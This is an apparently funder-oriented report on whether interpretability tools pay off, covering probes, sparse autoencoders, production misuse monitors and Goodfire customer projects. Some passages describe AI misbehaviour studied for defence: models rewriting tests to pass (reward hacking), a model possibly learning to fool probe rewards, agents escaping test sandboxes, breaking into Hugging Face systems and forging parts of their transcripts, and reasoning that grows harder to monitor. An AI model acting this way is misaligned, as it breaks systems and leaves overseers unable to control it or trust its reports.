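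Later work has mostly supported the negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, found that adding autoencoders to standard methods gave no consistent improvement, and that simpler tools could also find faults in datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which carries a corrigendum, reports that autoencoder features did not beat raw activations on any of eight text datasets. Some studies favour autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative results needn't conflict, because the studies use different baselines and combine information across tokens in different ways. In one study, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank when the probe they were compared with could also use the whole text.

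The probe's score may overstate how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on entire datasets held out of training and found an accuracy of about 82%. On one of these datasets, accuracy was 43% when the probe read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read a later token. On another, accuracy was 71% at the user's last token and 29% at the later one. Tuning a probe for one kind of attack may therefore make it worse at detecting another. Accuracy and AUROC measure different things, so the 82% accuracy doesn't contradict the AUROC of 0.999, but a company facing unfamiliar attacks shouldn't count on near-perfect detection.

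### Probes against a second model

A company can have another language model read the conversation instead of using a probe. In *AxBench*, the probe scored 0.940 at detection and a language model that read the text scored 0.929, a difference that hardly justifies building a probe. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Referring the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors below those of either method alone, though with wide error bars.

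A probe can also act sooner than a language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with three language models at detecting requests for help with hacking. The probes score every token as it arrives, while the language models receive each conversation already cut into chunks, which wouldn't happen in a live product.

These are real advantages, but the alignment researcher Sam Marks doubts that interpretability deserves credit for them. In the online discussion of the DeepMind results, he argued that a probe is not an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from the direction it finds. In his view, interpretability did worse than a standard machine-learning technique. A DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against autoencoders in particular, because they should at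 least have come close if they had found the right concepts.

Customers have no reason to care about this distinction, but funders do. If probes sell well, the revenue will pay for labelled data and better classifiers, and hardly any of it needs to go to research on how models compute their answers. Commercial success for probes would therefore be weak evidence of whether mechanistic interpretability still needs grants.

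Marks thinks interpretability is more useful where nobody can collect the right labels. For example, a model might learn to report what is true, or it might learn to report what its human graders believe. The graders' labels can't show which it learned, because the labels are wrong whenever the graders are. A tool that could find the two mechanisms inside the model might distinguish them. As a small demonstration, Marks and others removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using any data labelled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it looked.

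### Turning a probe into a training reward

Goodfire has tested a more ambitious use of probes in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Every attempt therefore needs a score. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer easily. But if a chatbot cites a court case, somebody has to look the case up, and a model makes a great many attempts in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) replaced most of these lookups with probes.

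They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, in fields such as law and biology. The method has six steps:

1. Gemma writes answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the claims that could be false and checks them by web search.
2. One probe learns to locate such claims from Gemma's activations. Another learns to predict which of them Gemini will find unsupported.
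3. When a probe flags a claim, a prompt asks Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it, and to write the retraction or correction.
4. Gemini grades a sample of these attempts. Two more probes learn to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. During training, an unchanged copy of the original Gemma processes each new attempt, and the appropriate probe reads the copy's activations. Its output is the estimated probability that the attempt dealt with the false claim properly.
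6. The copy also judges, in words, whether the attempt is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of the two judgments and the probe's estimate.

Suppose the model has cited a court case that doesn't exist. It substitutes a real case and gets the maximum score of 1 for both legibility and relevance. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the reward is 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the model had instead invented another case, with the same scores but an estimate of 0.1, the reward would be 0.1. Training then makes attempts like the higher-reward one more likely. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, a further adjustment keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. The copy stays unchanged to make it harder for the model to learn to fool the probes, a risk that safety researchers still debate.

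The finished system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original Gemma, with the probes still running after training and helping to pick the best of the model's 32 attempts at each flagged claim. Of every 100 claims the original model would have invented, 10 disappear because the trained model invents less and 13 because the corrections deal with them. Another 35 never arise because the model makes fewer mistakes in the rest of an answer once a correction appears in it.

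Training on the rewards therefore accounts for only part of the benefit. Without that training, using the same probes to flag claims and inserting the model's own corrections into the text gave a reduction of around 31%, so a company could get about half of the benefit from monitoring alone.

The model's improvement doesn't seem to come from vaguer answers. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained about 63 checkable claims, the same as before training. Inserting corrections reduced the number to 59, which explains a little of the 58%. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

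Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with two alternatives, one of which was prompting Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its ratings. This is the clearest technical advantage of looking inside a model in any of these experiments.

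Prasad and colleagues compared the probes on cost with the other alternative, which was to have Gemini check every attempt by web search. They estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, whereas computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818. Since the probes learn to predict Gemini's grades, one wouldn't expect them to be more accurate than Gemini.

In the finished system, the probes flagged only 56% of the invented claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were supported. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so if the probes learned a mistake that Gemini makes consistently, the scoring would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this. They all work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence than another internal one.

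The method makes most sense for a developer whose model answers questions on every subject, because no single database would cover them all and searching the web for every claim would cost too much.

### Catching a model that cheats

When a programmer asks an AI model to make a failing test pass, the model may rewrite the test instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model gets a high score in a way nobody intended. Companies that sell coding models have a reason to detect it, but reading the output isn't always enough because the result can look like success.

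*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking inside models by applying small classifiers to sparse autoencoder features at every token. These signs often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, and they persisted through the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A company could use such an early warning to stop a long task before the model does any damage or uses up more computing time. However, the experiments covered only one benchmark and a few families of models, and the pattern of the signals differed from model to model, so a company would probably have to refit the detector for each model it uses.

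Whether such a detector is worth running also depends on how many of its alarms are false. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its tasks, and a detector catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 2% of honest work. In 10,000 tasks, the detector catches 90 of the 100 cases of cheating and flags 198 honest tasks. Someone has to read all 288 alarms, and more than two-thirds of them are false. If the model cheated in 20% of tasks, the same detector would catch 1,800 cases and raise only 160 false alarms. Its AUROC could be the same at both rates of cheating.

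*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns against treating a good detection score as proof of a good alarm. It cites research in which a score of 0.998 didn't mean that the detector was identifying malicious content. Even an accurate warning only helps if acting on it improves the outcome. In another case, a model predicted an AI agent's failures with a score of 0.94, but acting on its warnings made the agent succeed less often.

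### Potts and the sceptics

Sceptics can point out that sparse autoencoders were the most fashionable tool in mechanistic interpretability for about a year and a half before many people compared them with simple alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticises most studies for judging the autoencoders by proxies, such as how accurately they rebuild activations. When people did compare them with prompting and plain probes, the simpler methods usually won. Sceptics also say, as one did in the debate over the rocket analogy, that it is hard to find major AI advances that came from interpretability.

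Potts thinks this is unfair, even though he co-wrote *AxBench*, which reported negative results itself. He lists cases in which understanding a model led to a better one. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a design that was the best of its time. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. That discovery led to better versions of a rival type of language model. Potts gives a similar example from image models and says he could make the list very long.

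Engineers in these cases used interpretability once, to design a better model, and didn't need to run the tool afterwards. A benchmark that attaches a tool to a finished model would miss this kind of benefit, which is a good reason not to judge the whole field by *AxBench*. But Potts's examples have no control group, so nobody knows how long engineers would have taken to find the same designs by trial and error. In a field that tries so many designs, it might have taken a few months.

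His other argument is less convincing. He says that every major innovation in AI comes from close analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that even informal analysis of this kind is interpretability. By that definition, a large share of engineers at AI companies already do interpretability, and their employers pay for it. The argument may improve the field's reputation, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund a particular project on autoencoders or induction heads.

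Potts is much more cautious about safety, where he says he has no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging how dangerous a model was, he would spend heavily on teams that try to make it misbehave and rely on them in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise. A company that reasoned the same way would buy testing now and treat interpretability as research.

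### Why a better tool might not sell

An experiment can establish that probes pick better corrections than a model grading its own work, but not how much a better correction is worth. A monitor that misses 44% of invented claims might be valuable to a website that currently checks nothing. A hospital that has to verify every claim would save little by using it, because staff would still have to check the claims that the monitor passed.

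The need for access to model internals also limits who can buy interpretability tools. Any tool that reads or changes activations requires this access, so firms can sell it only to developers and to companies that run open models themselves. Companies that use a model through an API usually see only its text. They can write prompts, pay for a second model, or use whatever monitoring the developer provides.

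Benchmarks also leave out most of the work of maintaining a tool. An employee can write a prompt in a few minutes and can often reuse it when the company changes models. A probe or steering direction is specific to one model, so somebody has to test it again after each update and perhaps train a new one. Many companies will decide that a small gain in accuracy doesn't justify this work.

An interpretability tool can sell without a technical advantage. A bank might buy one that makes its model no more accurate than a good prompt would, because the tool gives the bank something to show a regulator.

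## Interpretability in deployed AI systems

When a company pays to run a tool on live traffic every day, that is better evidence of the tool's commercial value than any benchmark. Probes, one kind of interpretability tool, are used this way. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by that month deployed systems in which a probe screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a language model. Google's probes target requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

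### Why a probe is cheap

A developer that wants to check every conversation for misuse can have a second language model read it. The second model has to pass every token through all of its layers, even though the chatbot has just done much the same thing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the chatbot. A probe instead reuses the activations the chatbot already computed.

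Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which comes to

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate model with 4 billion parameters also needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 billion operations per token. Even this small model therefore needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe.

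A middle course is to reuse most of the chatbot's computation and add a little more. In 2025 Anthropic tested a detector that added only one layer's worth. It performed slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the cost of running the model, but Anthropic warned against trusting the result until people had tried to get past the detector.

The saving depends on checking conversations as they happen. To keep all of the activations in the Gemma example for later, at two bytes each, a company would have to store about 377 kilobytes per token, or 377 megabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. If it doesn't store them, it has to run the model over old conversations again to apply a new probe to them. This matters for investigations, which can be very large. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions one at Anthropic that involved 481 million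 transcripts.

A company also has to extract the activations from the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for a trillion-parameter model, and explains that such models are harder to work with because they have more complex designs, reason over many steps and use outside tools. A developer does most of this work once, so it matters much less to a company with a billion conversations than to one with a thousand.

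### What Google and Anthropic run

Google DeepMind developed its probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings shaped the probes Google later put into versions of Gemini the public uses. The published error rates are for the research probes, so the deployed probes may do better or worse.

The research probe reads activations from a layer halfway through the model. Its training set had only 3,175 examples, and cybersecurity experts had labelled many of the attacks. The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash-Lite. The probe was therefore about as good as a language model, but clearly better only than the weakest one.

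Running Flash only on the cases where the probe was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as running it on every case. A company would welcome that saving even if the combination were no more accurate than Flash alone.

Anthropic started with a system that had no probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes language models that checked what users asked and what Claude answered, which added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In the replacement, a probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their scores:

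z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe's output still counts toward the decision because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. In tests on a fixed set of attacks, combining a probe with a language model worked better than combining two language models, whose mistakes were more similar.

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a company records what a new system would do without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the additional computation at about 1%.

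Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One language model that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, language model for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

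The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the last system with the second. The probe accounts for only part of that saving. The third system, which has no probe, already costs 5.4 times less than the second because it uses newer models, more efficient software and two-stage checking.

Adding the probe cut the cost by a further factor of eight, and the paper's figures explain why. In the third system, the small language model that read everything accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a nearly free probe leaves 23%. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which nearly halves the remainder:

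27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5.

Suppose the earlier system added $23.70 to every $100 Anthropic spent on running Claude. The two-stage system without a probe would add about $6.60, and the one with a probe about $0.80. Ordinary engineering therefore saves about $17, and the probe saves a little under $6. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running models would still save more than $50 million a year by using the probe, enough to employ many researchers.

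Testers did not do noticeably better against the cheaper system. They made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. The expected number was between one and two, based on the rate at which they had found weaknesses in the third system. These numbers are too small to conclude that the probe made the system safer.

### False alarms

A monitor that blocks harmless requests drives customers away. Google DeepMind chose its probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. It chose this weighting because attacks are rare and it almost never wants to block an ordinary user. A funder worried mainly about catastrophes might choose very different weights and get a different monitor from the same probe.

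With Google's weights, the research probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmless security questions, such as a student asking how criminals carried out a well-known data breach, are harder to tell from attacks. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of these questions and Flash 14%, so the probe was worse for most users but better for security professionals.

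Very long requests caused more trouble. Gemini can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several collections of computer code, and every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a probe raises an alarm whenever any one token looks suspicious, and a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of looking suspicious. A harmless question of 100 tokens would set it off about once in 10,000 times. If the tokens were independent, a harmless request of 900,000 tokens would set it off with probability

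1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%.

In Google's tests, one design that relied on the most suspicious tokens flagged 82% of very long harmless requests. The research probe flagged 1.2% of the same requests. It averages its scores over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, which reduces the effect of a single suspicious token because its neighbours are rarely all suspicious too. Training a probe on very long requests also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

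A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms for every million ordinary requests, so a company would want a second check before refusing any of them. At Anthropic, a million requests would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If one request in 10,000 were a real attack, the million would include 100 attacks, so at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Anthropic's probe saves a great deal of computing, but there is no sign that it reduces false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. In their own comparison, the earlier system's refusal rate was 0.073%, and two systems without probes refused slightly less often than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests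 than the separate classifiers did.

### The price of monitoring an open model

Companies that use open models can't rely on the developer to monitor them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is one of the most capable of these models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by two government testing bodies, found it well behind the most recent leading models at hacking, but anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's safeguards.

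In October 2026 Goodfire reported that its monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3. It put the cost at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $200,000 for the alternative of having a language model read them. Dividing by a million gives

- $0.000185 per exchange for the probe, or less than a fiftieth of a cent
- $0.20 per exchange for the language model.

The language model costs about 1,080 times as much as the probe. A company could pick a cheaper language model, but even if that one cost a tenth as much, the probe would still be about 100 times cheaper.

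Few companies would spend $200,000 to check a million exchanges; most would be more likely to check a sample. For $10,000, the language model could read 5% of the exchanges and would find at most about 5% of the attacks. The probe can check all the exchanges for $185, so for many companies the main benefit would be catching attacks in exchanges they would otherwise not have checked.

The cost of monitoring also depends on how many alarms people have to check. Suppose each session is a single exchange and one in 10,000 is malicious. A million sessions then include 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 93. If it also wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless sessions, the rate for Google's research probe on ordinary short requests, it raises about 7,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 76 is real.

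Having the language model read all the alarms would cost about $1,420, for a total of about $1,600. That is still less than 1% of the cost of having it read everything. If people read the alarms instead, at $5 each, the total would be more than $35,000, nearly all of it wages.

The 93% figure also comes from the product's vendor, and it depends heavily on which malicious sessions the test included. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before comparing prices.

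Hosting companies such as Baseten, which run open models for other businesses, are well placed to use these monitors because they can read activations that their customers never see. They could sell monitoring as part of the service.

### Why a company would run a misuse monitor

Most customers gain nothing when their chatbot refuses to help somebody else build a weapon, and some lose a little because the monitor occasionally blocks a harmless request. Production probes therefore don't fit the usual argument about easy alignment, in which customers notice a fault, complain and get it fixed.

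Companies run misuse monitors because they have promised to, because a disaster would ruin their reputation, or because the people in charge don't want to cause one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes such monitors as standard for the leading models. Once a company has decided to run a monitor, a cheaper one saves it money. But Anthropic would save the remaining $0.80 as well if it dropped its safeguard altogether, so the probe is commercially valuable only as long as the company, or somebody with power over it, cares about safety.

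Companies will probably need misuse monitors even if alignment turns out to be easy, because a model that does exactly what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Philanthropists therefore have little reason to pay to make these monitors cheaper, unless a grant would put them on models whose owners don't monitor at all.

### Monitoring a company's own agents

Safety-motivated funders care more about whether companies look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR then investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

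In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He also found none of them when he read OpenAI's 51-page report. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had successfully altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

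A simpler tool than interpretability would probably have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI said that its existing monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. The investigators also couldn't have examined the main model's activations afterwards, because METR couldn't query the model and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

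Henry also thinks the tools are immature. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviours of large models that act over many steps in complicated settings.

By the end of October, OpenAI was using probes to monitor its internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the monitoring system. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and people. As at Google and Anthropic, the check that uses the least compute runs first.

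Another reason for OpenAI's interest was that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as saying it was investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, text-based monitors will become less useful, and companies will have more reason to pay for probes. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

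OpenAI's probes are the best evidence so far that a company will use interpretability to look for misalignment as well as misuse. But OpenAI had just been through a very public security failure, and its usual way of monitoring models was getting worse. This matters to a philanthropist deciding how far to rely on companies, because neither circumstance is a reason to expect a company to act before something goes wrong.

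### Debugging models and training runs

Developers can use probes to detect that a model is misbehaving. Debugging requires finding out why and fixing it, which is closer to what interpretability researchers hoped to offer. There is much less evidence that companies use interpretability to debug models in production.

Goodfire is trying to sell interpretability. Its *Our Series B* describes a "model design environment" that the company uses itself and shares with customers, who can use it to examine models and data, change a model's behaviour and monitor the result. One of Goodfire's techniques, predictive data debugging, is used to find problems in training data. For example, if people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to prefer flattery, training on their ratings would strengthen the model's features that correspond to flattery. An engineer who predicted this could remove the examples responsible,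 or stop the training from strengthening those features, before any customer encountered the problem.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said on a podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, that Goodfire had replicated the technique on models as large as Kimi K3. He argued that interpretability's reputation for working only on toy models was out of date. The replication answers that common objection, but it doesn't show that a developer has used the technique to improve a model it then released.

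Balsam and his colleague Tom McGrath were more cautious about using interpretability to guide training directly, as Goodfire did when it used probes to reward a model for correcting invented claims. In another episode, Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, they agreed that such methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. They had a strong commercial incentive to say the opposite, so their caution is fairly strong evidence that the methods aren't ready for those models.

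A more modest use of probes is to monitor training without influencing the rewards. A developer could pause a run when a probe detects that the model is cheating, then look for the broken or impossible task that encouraged it. Training runs are expensive, so finding such a task early could save a lot of money. In September 2026 Goodfire was still researching how well these responses would work.

### From Ember to Silico

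Ember, an earlier Goodfire product, let programmers send text to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, inspect the features that responded, and turn them up or down. At launch, Goodfire called it the first hosted interface for mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire supplied both the model and the interpretability tools, so customers didn't need to handle activations themselves.

Ember seems unlikely to continue as a separate product. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces, the company is consolidating its interpretability work into a platform called Silico. Silico covers language models, life sciences and robotics.

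One possible explanation is that too few people wanted to adjust features. Ember's features came from sparse autoencoders, and in *AxBench*, steering with autoencoders did far worse than prompting, which is easy to try. But companies also merge successful products, and Goodfire may have found that customers wanted a complete set of tools. The change is weak evidence that access to features was hard to sell on its own. It is very little evidence about demand for interpretability as a whole, since Goodfire later sold monitors and tools for examining training data.

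### How much understanding the probes need

Google and Anthropic built their probes without working out how their models compute anything. Google DeepMind automated part of the design by giving a basic probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap between the basic probe and the best performance possible. The search required only the designs' error rates, not an explanation of what the activations meant.

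Anthropic's researchers trained their test probe on labels that a language model assigned by reading the conversations. They improved the probe by averaging its scores over 16 tokens during training and by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. These are good techniques for training classifiers, and they would work just as well if the activations came from another kind of machine. Sam Marks's doubt about whether interpretability deserves credit for probes therefore applies to the most successful products too.

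Mechanistic interpretability may still have helped indirectly. Researchers who study models' internals know which layers are worth reading and have built much of the software for reading them. Companies can hire these researchers to build probes, but don't have to pay them to reverse-engineer models as well.

Production probes make safety research on probes easier to use. Once a company has built the infrastructure to read activations from live conversations, a second probe takes almost no extra compute to run. A researcher who managed to collect the labels for a good deception probe would no longer have to persuade the company to build that infrastructure.

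## What customers say and what they buy

Google and Anthropic had the staff to build their own probes. Most companies would have to buy interpretability from a vendor, and surveys don't show whether they would.

Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, cited surveys in a 2025 profile of Goodfire showing that 47% of organisations had suffered at least one bad consequence from generative AI, and that 74% of companies in 2024 had yet to show tangible value from their AI investments. It blames both problems partly on the "black-box" nature of AI models.

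The figures don't establish that. A bad consequence could be a leaked document or a wrong price on a website, and a company might prevent either without looking inside a model. A company that gets no value from AI may have picked a poor use for it.

A company that names explainability as a barrier in a survey may not pay to remove it, since its answer doesn't commit it to spending anything. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 companies say they worry about opaque models, but only 100 of them have a budget for the problem, and 90 of those spend it on documentation, testing and tools like SHAP that don't examine the model's internals. Then 40% of companies would report being worried, but only 1% would be paying for interpretability.

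Contrary Research puts the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 20% a year. But this market includes any software that helps explain a model's outputs, so the estimate doesn't show how much customers spend on interpretability itself. Contrary Research also lists Weights & Biases, which sells dashboards for monitoring models, as a competitor of Goodfire.

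Customer projects are better evidence because somebody had a problem and put work into solving it. Goodfire took part in all five projects below and wrote most of the accounts of them. A vendor has little reason to publicise its failures, so these projects can show what interpretability is able to do for a customer but not how often it succeeds.

### Rakuten: finding personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has an AI agent that people write to in Japanese and English. Some messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to remove these before sending the messages to outside model providers. It needed a detector that was cheap enough to run on every message and missed very little. To protect users' privacy, Rakuten also had to train the detector entirely on invented messages.

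Researchers from both companies describe the detector in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Each message passes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the main one. A sparse autoencoder turns the small model's activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these.

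On Rakuten's real messages, this detector found more personal data than probes that read the raw activations. That surprised Goodfire, because autoencoders had usually done worse than such probes, including in Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Goodfire suggests that the large difference between invented and real messages may have helped the detector, and so may the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English text alone, the autoencoder had no advantage.

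The detector was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than large language models that performed about as well. When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal data, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, was 51%. The detector, which reads the same model's activations, scored 96%.

However, Goodfire also tested the much more ordinary approach of fine-tuning DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model. DeBERTa did as well as the autoencoder detector at marking exactly where each item began and ended, and better on a looser measure that counts an item as found if the detector flags at least half of its tokens. For example, a detector that flags nine tokens of a ten-token address fails the strict test but passes the looser one. If it flags only four, it fails both, and most of the address reaches the model provider.

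In *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, Goodfire promises "best-in-class recall" (recall is the share of items found) and doesn't mention DeBERTa. A buyer who read only that page would think the alternative was an expensive language model.

In the research report, Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. But it argues that a company can add more probes later at almost no extra cost, whereas adding a check to a fine-tuned model takes more training, which could make the model worse at its existing job. Suppose a fine-tuned model costs a tenth as much to run as Llama 3.1 8B, and each new check needs its own fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning would then be cheaper if Rakuten only wanted to check for personal data, but probes would be cheaper if it wanted more than ten checks.

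Rakuten deployed the autoencoder detector anyway. Goodfire calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's language model guardrails. The project also shows that a company without access to its main model's internals can still use interpretability tools by applying them to a small open model. This works for detecting personal data because the evidence is in the message, and any competent model can recognise an address. It wouldn't reveal whether the main model is deceiving its users, because the small model's activations don't contain the main model's plans.

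### Prima Mente: a blood test for Alzheimer's

Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. With an additional classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in a patient's blood. Prima Mente didn't know which of thousands of possible properties of the fragments the model was using, and testing each one takes laboratory time. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team as it finished training the model.

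Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes found both the chemical tags (methylation) and the length of each fragment encoded in the model's activations. Probes can't show which of these the model relies on, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the model's predictions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on it.

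They then tested fragment length without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length for each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 most consistently informative of these 2,478 candidates. They fitted a simple statistical model to data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study. For comparison, they did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

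| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't, the AUROC would come from 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of people. Each patient appears in 13 of those pairs, so one unusual patient could change the score by as much as 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap substantially, so the advantage of fragment length could be due to chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

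The research report calls the work an early proof of concept. Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. That claim seems premature until somebody finds the same pattern in many more patients. Still, the project gave Prima Mente what it needed, a good reason to test fragment length before thousands of other candidates.

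### Arc Institute and Mayo Clinic: reading the genome

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all forms of life. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on it and found features that respond to known biological structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Biologists can use the Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* to see where such features are active in 100 bacterial genomes.

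A feature that matches something biologists already know is a good check on the method but isn't a discovery. The more ambitious idea is to steer the features so that the model generates DNA with chosen properties. When Arc released Evo 2, Goodfire described this work as promising but still early.

Goodfire worked with Mayo Clinic to apply Evo 2 to a medical problem. When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic disease, a genetic counsellor can look up the child's mutations in ClinVar, a public database. But roughly 2 million of its 4.2 million entries list the effect as uncertain.

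Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe that predicts whether a mutation causes disease by comparing Evo 2's activations with and without the mutation. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter DNA mutations, better than existing methods. It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, even though its training included none.

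Other probes estimate which biological functions a mutation disrupts, and a language model turns these estimates into a written explanation. Another language model gave 154 explanations an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' estimates.

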